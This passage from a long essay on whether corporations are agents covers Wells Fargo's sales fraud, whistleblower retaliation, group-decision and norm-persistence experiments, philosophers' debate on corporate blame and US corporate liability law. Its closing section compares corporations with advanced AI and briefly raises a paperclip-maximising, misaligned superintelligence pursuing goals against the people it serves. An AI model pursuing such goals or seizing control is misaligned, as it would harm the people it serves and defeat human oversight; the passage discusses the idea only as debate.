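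The independent directors describe a memo from 2004 in which an internal investigator warned that cases of staff "gaming" the sales system had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. He wrote that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and were afraid of losing their jobs, and he recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The bank kept them for another twelve years. According to the directors, managers continued to treat the cheating as the work of individual wrongdoers, so each dismissal seemed to deal with the problem while the goals that helped cause it stayed in place.

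At least some employees who objected lost their jobs too. In April 2017 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces several whistleblower laws, ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager from the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had dismissed him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and to the ethics hotline. The agency found that his reports had contributed to his dismissal.

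These official accounts have their own biases. The independent directors were judging managers they had been responsible for supervising, and they placed much of the blame on the head of the retail bank. The regulator's charges were one side of a legal dispute. But the accounts agree that the goals conflicted with the rules, and they draw on the bank's own records.

### Divided tasks and replaceable people

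Wells Fargo's staff generally knew when they were opening a false account. In other companies the work is divided so finely that nobody sees enough of it to object. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated why General Motors had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Valukas found that the engineers handling complaints about stalling had treated them as a matter of customer convenience, because they did not realise that the airbags would fail too. Other people in the company had designed the airbags to work that way. Someone who knew both facts would have had good reason to demand a recall, but each group knew only one.

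Dividing up the work can also weaken the objections of people who know what is going on, because it makes them doubt that their refusal would change anything. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* with 252 participants, mostly students, who could earn €10 by agreeing to the killing of a healthy mouse. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and had no use for them, so all would have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

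Of the 124 people who decided alone whether to have one mouse killed for money, 46.0 per cent agreed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who agreed received €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. In this condition 58.6 per cent agreed, although a person whose choice decided the outcome would be killing eight mice instead of one.

Let *c* be how bad a participant would feel about the death of the mice, as a multiple of how much she values the €10. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to the other seven all refusing. If she takes the money, the mice die and her payoff is 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice survive only if everyone else refuses too, so her expected payoff is −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is therefore at least as good for her whenever *c* is no greater than 1/*p*.

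Someone deciding alone has a *p* of 1, and refuses if the deaths matter more to her than €10. A participant for whom they matter five times as much as the money would therefore refuse if she were alone. In a group, with the same values, she takes the money if she thinks there is at most a 20 per cent chance that all the others will refuse. Consistent with the formula, participants who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more willing to agree to the killing.

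In every group at least one person agreed to take the money, so all the mice died, even though about 41 per cent of the participants in groups had refused. The outcome would have been the same if every member had agreed, so anyone who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that these groups cared nothing for mice.

Falk and colleagues then replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves rather than have €15 donated. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, the figure was 58.3 per cent. It rose by another 12.5 percentage points when the groups repeated the task, but repetition made almost no difference among people deciding alone. In a third version, group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Only two of the 30 groups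 preserved the donation, and once somebody had cancelled it, almost everyone after them took the money.

Some people refuse even when they believe that refusing will change nothing. In the first round of the charity experiment, 17 participants in the simultaneous groups were certain that their choice would make no difference, and three of them still chose the donation. For the mouse experiment, Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of participants would never have taken the money, whatever they expected of others. These shares may not carry over to a company, because the participants were students in a single session, not employees with mortgages. But people at work also reason that their refusal would make no difference. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. If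 he had refused to go on, Fastow said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Davis is in a similar position. If any other clerk in the branch is willing to sell the product, a customer who asks for it will get it, and Davis's refusal affects only Davis. This depends on how the bank organises the work. In the experiment, one willing person was enough to cause the harm, but if a company requires all eight engineers to sign before it ships a part, any of them can stop it. Replaceability also matters less when a refusal takes a long time to get around, for example because few other people can do the job.

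### What happens to people who report wrongdoing

An employee who complains formally, or goes to a regulator or a newspaper, risks retaliation. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 45 per cent of US workers in the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey said they had seen wrongdoing at work. Of these, 65 per cent had reported it, and 22 per cent of those who did said they had suffered retaliation. Among those who stayed silent, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

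These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 workers, about 64 suffered retaliation and about 72 kept quiet partly because they feared it. On these figures, retaliation deterred at least as many people as it punished, so a company may need to punish very few people to keep many others silent.

Later US editions of the survey reported much higher rates of retaliation, 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Workplaces probably did not change that much in nine years. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as retaliation, and changes to the questions or the sample could greatly alter the figure.

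*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined who exposed the frauds in all reported cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 draft credited employees with revealing 19 per cent of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16 per cent), the media (14 per cent), auditors (14 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6 per cent), the main regulator of listed companies. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said that their employer had dismissed them, pressured them to resign or significantly changed their duties.

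Money affects whether employees report fraud. Under American law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what the government recovers. These rewards are available in much of health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, but only 14 per cent in industries where such rewards were not available. Health-care workers may differ from other employees in other ways, but the gap suggests that many people who know about a fraud keep quiet because they would lose too much by speaking up.

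Samples like this leave out most of the people who matter for the question. They exclude frauds that stayed secret, along with the employees who knew and said nothing. They also leave out employees whose complaints led the company to fix the problem quietly, which makes retaliation look more common than it is, and employees who complained, lost their jobs and never proved their case, which has the opposite effect. The samples don't cover small and private companies, and they wouldn't include Davis, who objects to something legal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, so employees with purely moral objections may be both the least protected and the least studied.

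### Patterns that outlive the people who started them

Selection, pay and punishment all require somebody to apply them. Laboratory experiments suggest that a group can also pass on a practice that nobody enforces, even after everyone who started it has left.

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran an experiment using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People without outside influence estimated that the light moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers in groups with planted participants who claimed to see it move 15 or 16 inches, and the newcomers gave inflated estimates too. After each round, or "generation", the experimenters replaced one member, beginning with the planted participants, until none of them remained.

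The false norm lasted for four or five generations after the last planted participant left, but it shrank steadily until it disappeared. Each newcomer gave an estimate somewhat closer to what people ordinarily see than the older members did, then became an older member whom the next newcomer listened to.

In 1976, MacNeil and Sherif argued in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the norm had faded so fast because it was so far-fetched. They repeated the experiment with planted participants who gave a wider and more believable range of estimates. The range was 9 to 15 inches in one condition and 15 to 21 in the other. Groups with no planted participants settled at around 4 to 6 inches. The table gives the share of the newcomers' estimates that fell within the planted range.

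| Generation after the last planted participant left | Planted range 9–15 inches | Planted range 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 55% |
| Second | 82% | 23% |
| Fourth | 70% | 5% |
| Sixth | 29% | 0% |
| Eighth | 25% | 0% |

Each condition had only two groups, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the columns is large. The more moderate norm still had a clear influence after the whole membership had been replaced twice, whereas the extreme one had almost disappeared after four generations.

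MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan that is closer to ordinary work. Three people each chose a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. They could use at least 25 procedures to do this. Weick and Gilfillan taught some groups an easy procedure and others a difficult one, then replaced the members one at a time for eleven generations. The groups taught the difficult procedure abandoned it by the fourth generation. The groups taught the easy one kept it to the end, although other procedures would have worked just as well.

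In a variation on the autokinetic experiment, described by Kashima (2014) in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, the sociologist Lynne Zucker told some participants to think of their group as something like an organisation, with posts that stay the same when their holders leave. Groups given this instruction passed the norm on more strongly than groups without it. In a later review, Zucker (1987) defines institutionalised patterns partly as ones built into formal structures that are not tied to particular people. Thinking of themselves as holders of a post seems to make people more likely to do what the previous holders did.

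These experiments support the idea that a corporation's conduct can stay the same while its people change. They also show that a practice fades quickly when nobody rewards it and it conflicts with what newcomers can see for themselves. A new clerk at Wells Fargo could see that customers did not want eight products, but the sales goals lasted because the bank enforced them every day.

### Firms that depart from what the market rewards

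Davis might persuade everyone at the bank, including its chief executive, to give up the product. The bank would then face competitors that still sell it. If the product is very profitable, those competitors may grow faster, borrow more cheaply and perhaps buy the bank.

The economist Armen Alchian set out the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He wanted to explain why economists could predict how firms behave when managers often have no idea which decision will maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road. An observer could predict where to find them and might think they had chosen wisely, although none of them had known about the petrol. Similarly, firms that happen to do what makes money survive, and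 others copy them.

In this process, nobody has to punish or even notice a firm's objection. But the pressure is limited. Alchian held that a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the maximum, so a bank with comfortable margins can drop a product for reasons of conscience. A controlling owner who cares about something other than money can forgo extra profit for years, as the founders of craigslist did.

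Markets can also reward the wrong thing. Most of Wells Fargo's false accounts earned the bank very little, but the Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2020 that the bank had misled investors by promoting cross-selling figures that included unwanted accounts. Investors were rewarding the number of products per customer, so for a while a bank that inflated that number could do better than an honest one.

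### Where control fails

Members often deviate despite these pressures. The CFA Institute cites an estimate by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that fraud costs a typical company about 5 per cent of its revenue. Nobody can measure hidden fraud precisely, but any fraud by members shows that the organisation does not fully control them.

Employees can also enforce their own rules on one another, even when those rules work against the company's goals. In the early 1930s, researchers watched fourteen men assemble telephone equipment at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. The company paid the whole group more if it produced more. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men still kept output at what they considered a fair day's work. They mocked colleagues who worked too fast and sometimes hit them on the upper arm.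 The group thus treated a man who followed the company's operative mandate as a deviant.

Leaks avoid retaliation by taking the dispute outside the company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal research on the harm its services might do. She had already left, so the company could no longer threaten her job. A leak gives outsiders information, but the same managers still make the decisions, and they may respond by restricting access to internal research.

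Open protest has sometimes changed a company's policy. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Around 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June a senior executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a few days later the company published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

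Several of the usual mechanisms were weak in this case. Google had hired people who were used to arguing about its decisions on internal forums. AI specialists were scarce and rival companies were eager to hire them, so those at Google had less to fear from dismissal and were harder to replace. They also acted together, so they had much less reason to think that refusing was pointless. The contract was a small part of Google's business, although leaked internal emails suggested it might grow considerably.

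The employees' victory did not last. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the commitment not to work on weapons. By then Google faced stronger competition in AI and had many more employees than in 2018, and some of the protesters had left. The employees had changed a decision and a published policy, but the same people could still rewrite that policy.

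### Does suppression serve the corporation or some of its members?

A realist can see these mechanisms as a corporation keeping its parts in order, much as a person sticks to a plan by resisting temptation, while a critic can see them as managers making other people do what the managers want. Both readings fit a story in which Davis objects, gets a warning and gives in.

The pressure may also have no purpose. In the autokinetic groups, the older members influenced each newcomer towards a false estimate, but they gained nothing from it and had no plan to preserve it. Pressure to conform therefore does not show that a group is an agent unless the pressure depends on a goal in the right way. If a bank's planners conclude that a product no longer makes money, and the bank then stops punishing people who refuse to sell it, the punishment was serving a goal, but if it continues out of habit, it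 was not. The evidence would be stronger still if managers who could no longer use quotas found another way to reach the same target.

One can distinguish a corporate goal from the goals of a few powerful people by tracing the pressure on members up the hierarchy. Davis's manager may insist on sales because she has a target of her own, as may the regional manager above her. Each dominates the people below and has little freedom to relent. If someone higher up could relax the targets without losing much, but keeps them because they suit her, domination is the better description. If there is no such person, because the directors would dismiss a chief executive who relaxed the targets and shareholders would replace directors who allowed it, the pressure does not come from any one member's wishes.

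Five days after the settlement of September 2016, while John Stumpf was still chief executive, Wells Fargo announced that it would abolish its retail sales goals. He and his colleagues evidently had the power to end the goals and could have done so earlier, which supports the view that particular executives kept the system going. They also had a personal interest in it, since much of their pay was in shares and investors liked the cross-selling figures.

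The investigator's warning of 2004 fits this view less well. It came three years before Stumpf became chief executive and Carrie Tolstedt took charge of the retail bank, so the problem had already survived one change of leadership. But both had held senior posts in retail banking before 2007, and a bank that promotes people who are good at meeting sales goals will tend to get leaders who believe in them. A better test would have been whether the goals survived under a chief executive from outside the bank whose pay did not depend on its share price. If they had, it would have been harder to call them anybody's personal project.

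It would also help to know what the members privately thought. If most employees approved of the goals and a few objected, the majority was imposing its view on a minority. If most of them objected, as the investigator's memo suggests, they may have gone along because each believed that refusing alone would achieve nothing. An anonymous survey of the branches could have shown which was true, if the staff believed it was anonymous.

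## Who is to blame when a corporation does wrong?

In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices. A month earlier its former chief executive, John Stumpf, had accepted a personal penalty of $17.5 million and a lifetime ban from banking. His penalty punished him for what he had done or failed to do, but it is harder to say whom the $3 billion punished, since a bank cannot feel a loss and many of the people who opened false accounts had already left.

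Philosophers have debated corporate agency mainly because of cases in which a corporation does wrong. Most people think that only an agent can deserve blame. A flood may make us angry, but we don't blame the river. So if a company can deserve blame in addition to its people, it must literally be an agent. Whether companies are morally responsible matters because people want to punish them. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez 2019) notes that nobody needs to know whether a thermostat is morally responsible, because nobody wants to punish one.

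Explaining how a corporation came to do wrong doesn't settle who is to blame. If some blame remained after each person at Wells Fargo had received a fair share, even a complete account of what individuals did would leave out something that matters morally.

### Pettit's case for blaming the company

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and the captain had no light on the bridge to warn him. Captains had asked for such lights, but managers had dismissed the requests. The judge who led the inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. But a manslaughter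 prosecution of the company and several individuals collapsed in 1990.

Pettit thinks a company can be to blame for wrongdoing if it meets the same three conditions he applies to human beings.

- It faces a choice between options that differ in value, so that it could do something good or bad.
- It can judge which options are better, and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
- It has enough control over its actions to follow that judgement.

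A toddler fails the second condition and a sleepwalker fails the third. Someone who could have judged or acted well only with difficulty may have a partial excuse.

Any group agent that acts in the world will meet the first condition. To meet the second, a company needs some way of forming judgements about value, and Pettit points out that its members can vote on these as they vote on anything else. A ferry company's board can ask whether its timetable is dangerous as well as whether it is profitable. Many boards seldom ask such questions, but they are still able to.

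Control is the difficult condition, because individuals carry out everything a company does and so appear to control it. Pettit answers by comparing the company to water that boils in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule cracked the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a ferry company can arrange its rotas and rules so that somebody will take the ship out on time, whoever is on duty. In Pettit's view, the company and the officer then both control the sailing, at different levels, and both can be responsible for it.

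Pettit then argues that we should use this ability to blame companies. The people who carry out a company's decisions often have good excuses, such as not knowing how their work would combine with other people's or acting under heavy pressure. If we blame only individuals, he argues, nobody will fully answer for a wrong done by an agent that met all three conditions. He also fears that people would exploit this by setting up organisations that do harm while leaving each member with an excuse. Blaming the company gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on the board.

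### Velasquez: whose intention, and whose body?

Manuel Velasquez rejected corporate responsibility in 1983, in reply to French. He holds that, negligence and omissions aside, an act belongs to whoever forms the intention to do it and carries it out by moving a body under their direct control. A manager who signs a false safety certificate decides to sign it and moves the hand that signs it. A company has no mind to form an intention and no body to move directly.

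One practical objection to blaming the company is that if prosecutors are content to do so, the people who did the wrong may never face justice. Another is that punishing a company will also hurt cleaners, customers and shareholders who had no part in the wrong. Velasquez also worries that people who think of a company as a whole person will be willing to sacrifice its members for the company's sake.

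Bhargava and Velasquez think Pettit's idea of a shortfall is confused. A bad event does not create a fixed quantity of blame that somebody must receive, and sometimes nobody is to blame. People also would not escape blame by creating an organisation to hide behind, because they would be responsible for creating it for that purpose.

They then present the realist with a dilemma. If some members are to blame for what the company did, the company could act only as those members made it act, so it has the same excuse as a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired to make him commit a crime. If no member is to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is, even if it wanted the outcome. In their example, a Mafia boss plans to shoot a rival at a wedding, but before he can do so, his toddler mistakes a loaded gun for a toy and kills the man. The boss intended the death, but he is not guilty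 of murder, because his intention did not cause it.

Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a realist needs to show how the company's attitudes led to the harm. This is not hard in the ferry case, where managers' settled practice was to put the timetable first and turn down safety requests, so the captain had no warning light. They also challenge realists to explain why BP would not be to blame for an oil spill caused by a foreign government's mole. One answer is that BP would not meet Pettit's third condition, because its policies would not have controlled what the mole did.

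A company might also bring about an act by ordering an employee to perform it. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that the members who take the company's orders also give them, so nobody has really received an order. This may be true of three directors who run a business by themselves, but not of a new clerk at Wells Fargo who had to meet a sales goal others had set before she arrived.

### Are corporations puppets?

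The comparison with a rewired brain assumes that members act on a company from outside. The philosopher Kendy Hess rejects this assumption in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014). She argues that companies act from their own commitments and respond to reasons, and that an agent that does this acts freely.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, illustrate such commitments with Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals. Acme aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible, and believes that new products increase profits. If a clean version of a new product is ruinously expensive, Acme will probably weaken its environmental aim. If the clean version sells well, Acme will advertise it. Its staff may care about neither profit nor the environment, but they do their jobs in ways that fit Acme's commitments, so the company behaves consistently.

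Companies can acquire commitments through a board vote, but Hess thinks they also acquire them without anyone deciding. One department solves its own part of a problem, the next department works around that solution, and eventually the company has a settled way of doing things that nobody chose. She thinks earlier theories, including List and Pettit's, do not allow for this, even though large companies depend on it because their specialists seldom have time to meet.

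Hess allows that people can manipulate a company. If someone imposed a belief on Acme that violated its existing commitments, this would resemble brainwashing, and the belief would not be Acme's own. She thinks such cases are rare, because even a new chief executive has to work with the structures already in place.

Whether a corporation's goals are its own depends on the company. Wells Fargo's sales goals survived a change of chief executive and years of internal warnings, so it makes sense to treat them as the bank's own. It is more plausible to see a firm with a controlling founder as the founder's puppet.

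Hess's view also weakens the objection that blaming corporations lets guilty individuals escape blame. She holds that members remain responsible for what they contribute to a company's commitments and for how they carry them out. On this view, blaming the company does not reduce Stumpf's blame. There is a real risk that prosecutors will accept a payment from the company rather than pursue individuals, but that is a fault in how they use their powers.

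Some philosophers think that an agent acts freely only if it could have acted differently, and Hess says little about this requirement. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, argues that group agents can meet it too. He also gives a reason to blame companies even after their staff have been replaced. Exxon made accurate climate predictions in the 1970s and 1980s, then spent decades disparaging climate science in public. List thinks most of us would not say that the company stopped being responsible when the employees involved left.

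Another doubt is whether something that cannot feel guilt can properly be blamed. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can have a state that plays the same role as guilt, even if it feels nothing. A company in this state would recognise that it had done wrong, treat the wrong as a reason to make amends, and change how it operates. They claim only that if companies can have the equivalent of beliefs, they can have the equivalent of guilt. They acknowledge that some readers will instead conclude that it is a mistake to define moral agency by what an agent's states do.

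### A violation that nobody knew about

Imagine a chemical company that stores solvent in two buildings on one site. Evans runs the north store and knows that it holds six tonnes. Foster runs the south store and knows that it also holds six. Grant, in the legal department, knows that a company must notify the fire service if it keeps more than ten tonnes on a site, but has never seen the stock figures. Together, these facts show that the company is breaking the law by keeping twelve tonnes without notifying the fire service, but each person knows only one of them. When a fire breaks out, the firefighters do not know what is in the buildings, and two of them are badly burned.

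Velasquez would look for someone who intended to break the law and acted on that intention, and find nobody. Evans, Foster and Grant all did their jobs. A manager who should have made sure stock figures reached the lawyers might be negligent, and if so, is to blame. If every manager had a reasonable excuse, the injuries were an accident.

Pettit would ask whether the company could have judged the danger and acted on its judgement. Its records contained all the evidence, and it could have sent the stock figures to Grant. If it had kept its departments apart to save money, or had ignored an earlier near miss, he would have good grounds to blame it even if no manager had done much wrong.

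But it does not follow that the company *knew* it was breaking the law. On the functional account, a belief has to guide what an agent does. The company never put the three facts together, so nothing it did depended on the total. A man may know that his sister's birthday is on 3 March and that today is 3 March, yet forget to call her because he never puts the two facts together. He is thoughtless but has not deliberately ignored her, and by the same standard the chemical company was careless.

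The case changes if the company's purchasing software adds up the stock in both buildings and orders more whenever the total falls below twelve tonnes. The company then relies on the total every week, although no employee has looked at it. A functionalist could say that the company knows how much solvent it has. To say that it knowingly breaks the law, one would also have to show that Grant's knowledge of the limit affects what the company does.

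### How American courts make companies guilty

American courts usually rely on vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so they avoid the question of what the company itself knows. The US Supreme Court approved this approach for federal crimes in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway company whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Since then, a company has generally been guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

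A company can be guilty in this way even if it had forbidden the employee's act. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction after a purchasing agent at its hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. The threat was against company policy, and the agent's manager had told him not to take part in such a boycott. The agent admitted that he had made the threat partly out of personal anger.

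Vicarious liability does not require a corporate mind. A court finds a guilty employee and attributes the crime to the company, much as it might make a dog's owner pay for a bite. Velasquez could accept this rule as a way to make companies careful while denying that they deserve moral blame. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a law review article, finds the criminal version harder to defend because criminal law normally reserves responsibility for those who exercise free will. The article concedes that this problem has no satisfactory theoretical solution.

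English law traditionally required a guilty person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". Prosecutors in the ferry case could not find one, so the case against the company failed. This rule makes small companies easier to convict than large ones, since the owner of a small firm often does the work in person. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to include the acts of senior managers.

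Under either approach, the chemical company would be hard to convict of a crime that requires knowledge, because no single employee knew enough. American prosecutors have sometimes relied instead on the doctrine of collective knowledge, which lets a court combine what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987.

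Federal law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer at a Boston branch handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and left with the cash. The bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the other parts, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge when they divide work, and should not escape liability by doing so.

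The crime also required the bank to have acted wilfully, and the teller's knowledge of the cheques and a lawyer's knowledge of the rule do not add up to a decision to break the law. The courts therefore also considered whether the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report. In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the conviction really rested on this indifference, and that other lawyers had treated the case as authority for a much broader doctrine than the courts had ever applied.

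Some later courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a fraud claim against Science Applications International Corporation, which had told a government agency that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court set aside the fraud finding because combining knowledge this way could make a company liable for a knowing falsehood even if no employee knew the statement was false.

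The critics have a good point about knowledge, but their argument does not clear every company whose staff knew only fragments. A company that separates its departments so that nobody will notice a violation has done something worse than one whose records happen to be in two buildings. A law against failing to connect the facts would apply to the chemical company without treating it as if it had known about the twelve tonnes. An organisation can also display "indifference" over many years, by never asking for reports and not passing on warnings. On this point the law comes close to Pettit's view of the ferry company.

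### Who pays when a company is punished?

Wells Fargo had about 4.1 billion shares in early 2020, so its $3 billion settlement cost shareholders roughly 73 cents a share. An investor who had sold in 2015, when investors were still impressed by the cross-selling figures, paid none of this. Unless the share price already reflected the expected penalty, an investor who bought in 2019 paid her share of it, even though the misconduct had ended by 2016.

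Employees can lose more when a corporation is punished. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, a large accounting partnership, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. It was already losing clients, and the conviction ended its auditing business. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

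Hasnas (2012) accepts that the threat of punishing a whole company can make managers prevent wrongdoing, but he thinks it is unjust to punish people for what others did. He therefore concludes that holding corporations morally responsible is acceptable only if it has no practical consequences. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's claim that companies can bear responsibility, but argues that we should not hold them responsible, because doing so achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve in other ways.

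Punishing a human being also harms the innocent. When a judge sends a father to prison, his children suffer, and few people think this makes the sentence unjust in itself. A realist can treat a shareholder's loss as a similar side effect. Velasquez would answer that the father suffers too, whereas in a company there is nobody else to feel the punishment. This is a serious objection to punishing companies to make them suffer, but it has less force against penalties that aim at repair, such as compensating victims or placing an outside monitor in the company. How much the shareholders gained from the wrong also matters, since taking back an illegal profit leaves them no worse off than if the company had obeyed the law.

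### What people mean when they say that a company knew

Ordinary speech seems to favour the realist, since people say that a bank lied or that an oil company knew. In experiments published in 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested how far this goes by asking people to rate how natural various sentences about an imaginary corporation sounded. People were comfortable with sentences in which the corporation believed, wanted or intended something, but found it much odder to say that it was experiencing great joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts and plans to corporations, but not conscious feelings.

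Later researchers challenged this conclusion. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery objected in 2009 that some of the sentences differed in other ways. For example, it sounded more natural to say that the corporation was "upset about the court's recent ruling" than that it was "feeling upset", but only the first phrase gives a reason. In 2010 Adam Arico reported that sentences about corporate feelings sounded more natural when they included such context. That same year, Bryce Huebner and colleagues found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups.

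Researchers also disagree about whether people who attribute mental states to a company are thinking of the company itself. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols argued in 2013 that people often understand such statements to be about the group's members. But Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues reported in 2014 that people sometimes attribute a mental state to a group while denying that any member has it. In a second experiment, they scanned people's brains and found that regions associated with thinking about other minds were about as active for groups as for individuals.

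These findings bear on what sentences about companies mean. If people attribute a belief to a company and deny it to every member, then "the company believes" is not always shorthand for a claim about its members' beliefs, contrary to what some reductionists have held. But people can mean a sentence literally and be wrong, as those who accused their neighbours of witchcraft were. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and almost all of them described the shapes as if they had aims. A brain scan could show that the viewers were thinking about minds, but it would not show that the shapes had minds.

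How people think about companies may also distort how they blame them. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier reported in 2015 that companies provoked anger when they did wrong but little sympathy when they were victims, and linked this to the belief that companies can think but cannot feel. The blogger nablatheta suggests in *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them* that if Coca-Cola were a man, his neighbours would consider him a sociopath because he would care only about money. The blogger thinks the mistake is to expect a company to respond to appeals to conscience, and recommends changing its incentives. A fine is one such incentive, so a regulator could follow this advice by fining a company that broke the law, without deciding whether it deserved blame.

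## What does the answer imply for comparing corporations with advanced AI?

Corporations and AI systems are both artificial, and both can appear to pursue goals that most people do not share. Several writers have therefore used the long record of corporations to predict how advanced AI will behave. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they disagree about what a corporation is. If corporations have goals of their own, their record may be evidence about machines that do too, but if they are tools, it is better evidence about the people who use tools.

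### Corporations as slow AI

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers was an early advocate of comparing corporations with AI. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. He argues that a corporation fits because it also makes plans and draws conclusions, using knowledge that it keeps partly in databases and mostly in the minds and skills of its staff.

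Kuipers argues that a large company is a separate agent from its most powerful member, mainly on the evidence that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He writes that this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The firing shows that Apple was not simply Jobs's tool, but Apple might still have been the tool of the managers who defeated him. Kuipers answers that the managers' struggle was also how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. He limits the claim to large companies because he thinks a tiny one is effectively the same agent as its founders.

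Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. He worried more about corporations, which can use their wealth to influence the laws meant to control them. In the worst case, he thought people would end up like chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction but whose lives are controlled by others.

In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" (Stross, 2018). He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything within reach into them. Companies sell different things, such as beer, cars or insurance, but they all pursue revenue because they go bust without it. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with different final goals have reasons to seek the same means. Stross thinks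 regulation restrains companies imperfectly, because regulators often come from the industries they regulate and laws lag behind technology.

According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross and the writer Ted Chiang both see corporations as slow AIs, and Stross thinks that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting their fear of their own companies onto computers. But Stross allows that chief executives can train a company to serve their own desires, at least until these damage the company, so his slow AIs are partly agents and partly tools.

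In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people do, a quality superintelligence thinks better, and a collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, says corporations come closest to the collective kind because they can design every part of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places. But Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

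### What people conclude from the comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes three ways people use the comparison. Some say corporations are the real threat, and society should control them much more tightly or get rid of them. Others say corporations have made people far richer with fairly minor side effects, so a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, can't be so bad. A third group says society has learned to keep corporations under control and could apply the same methods to AI.

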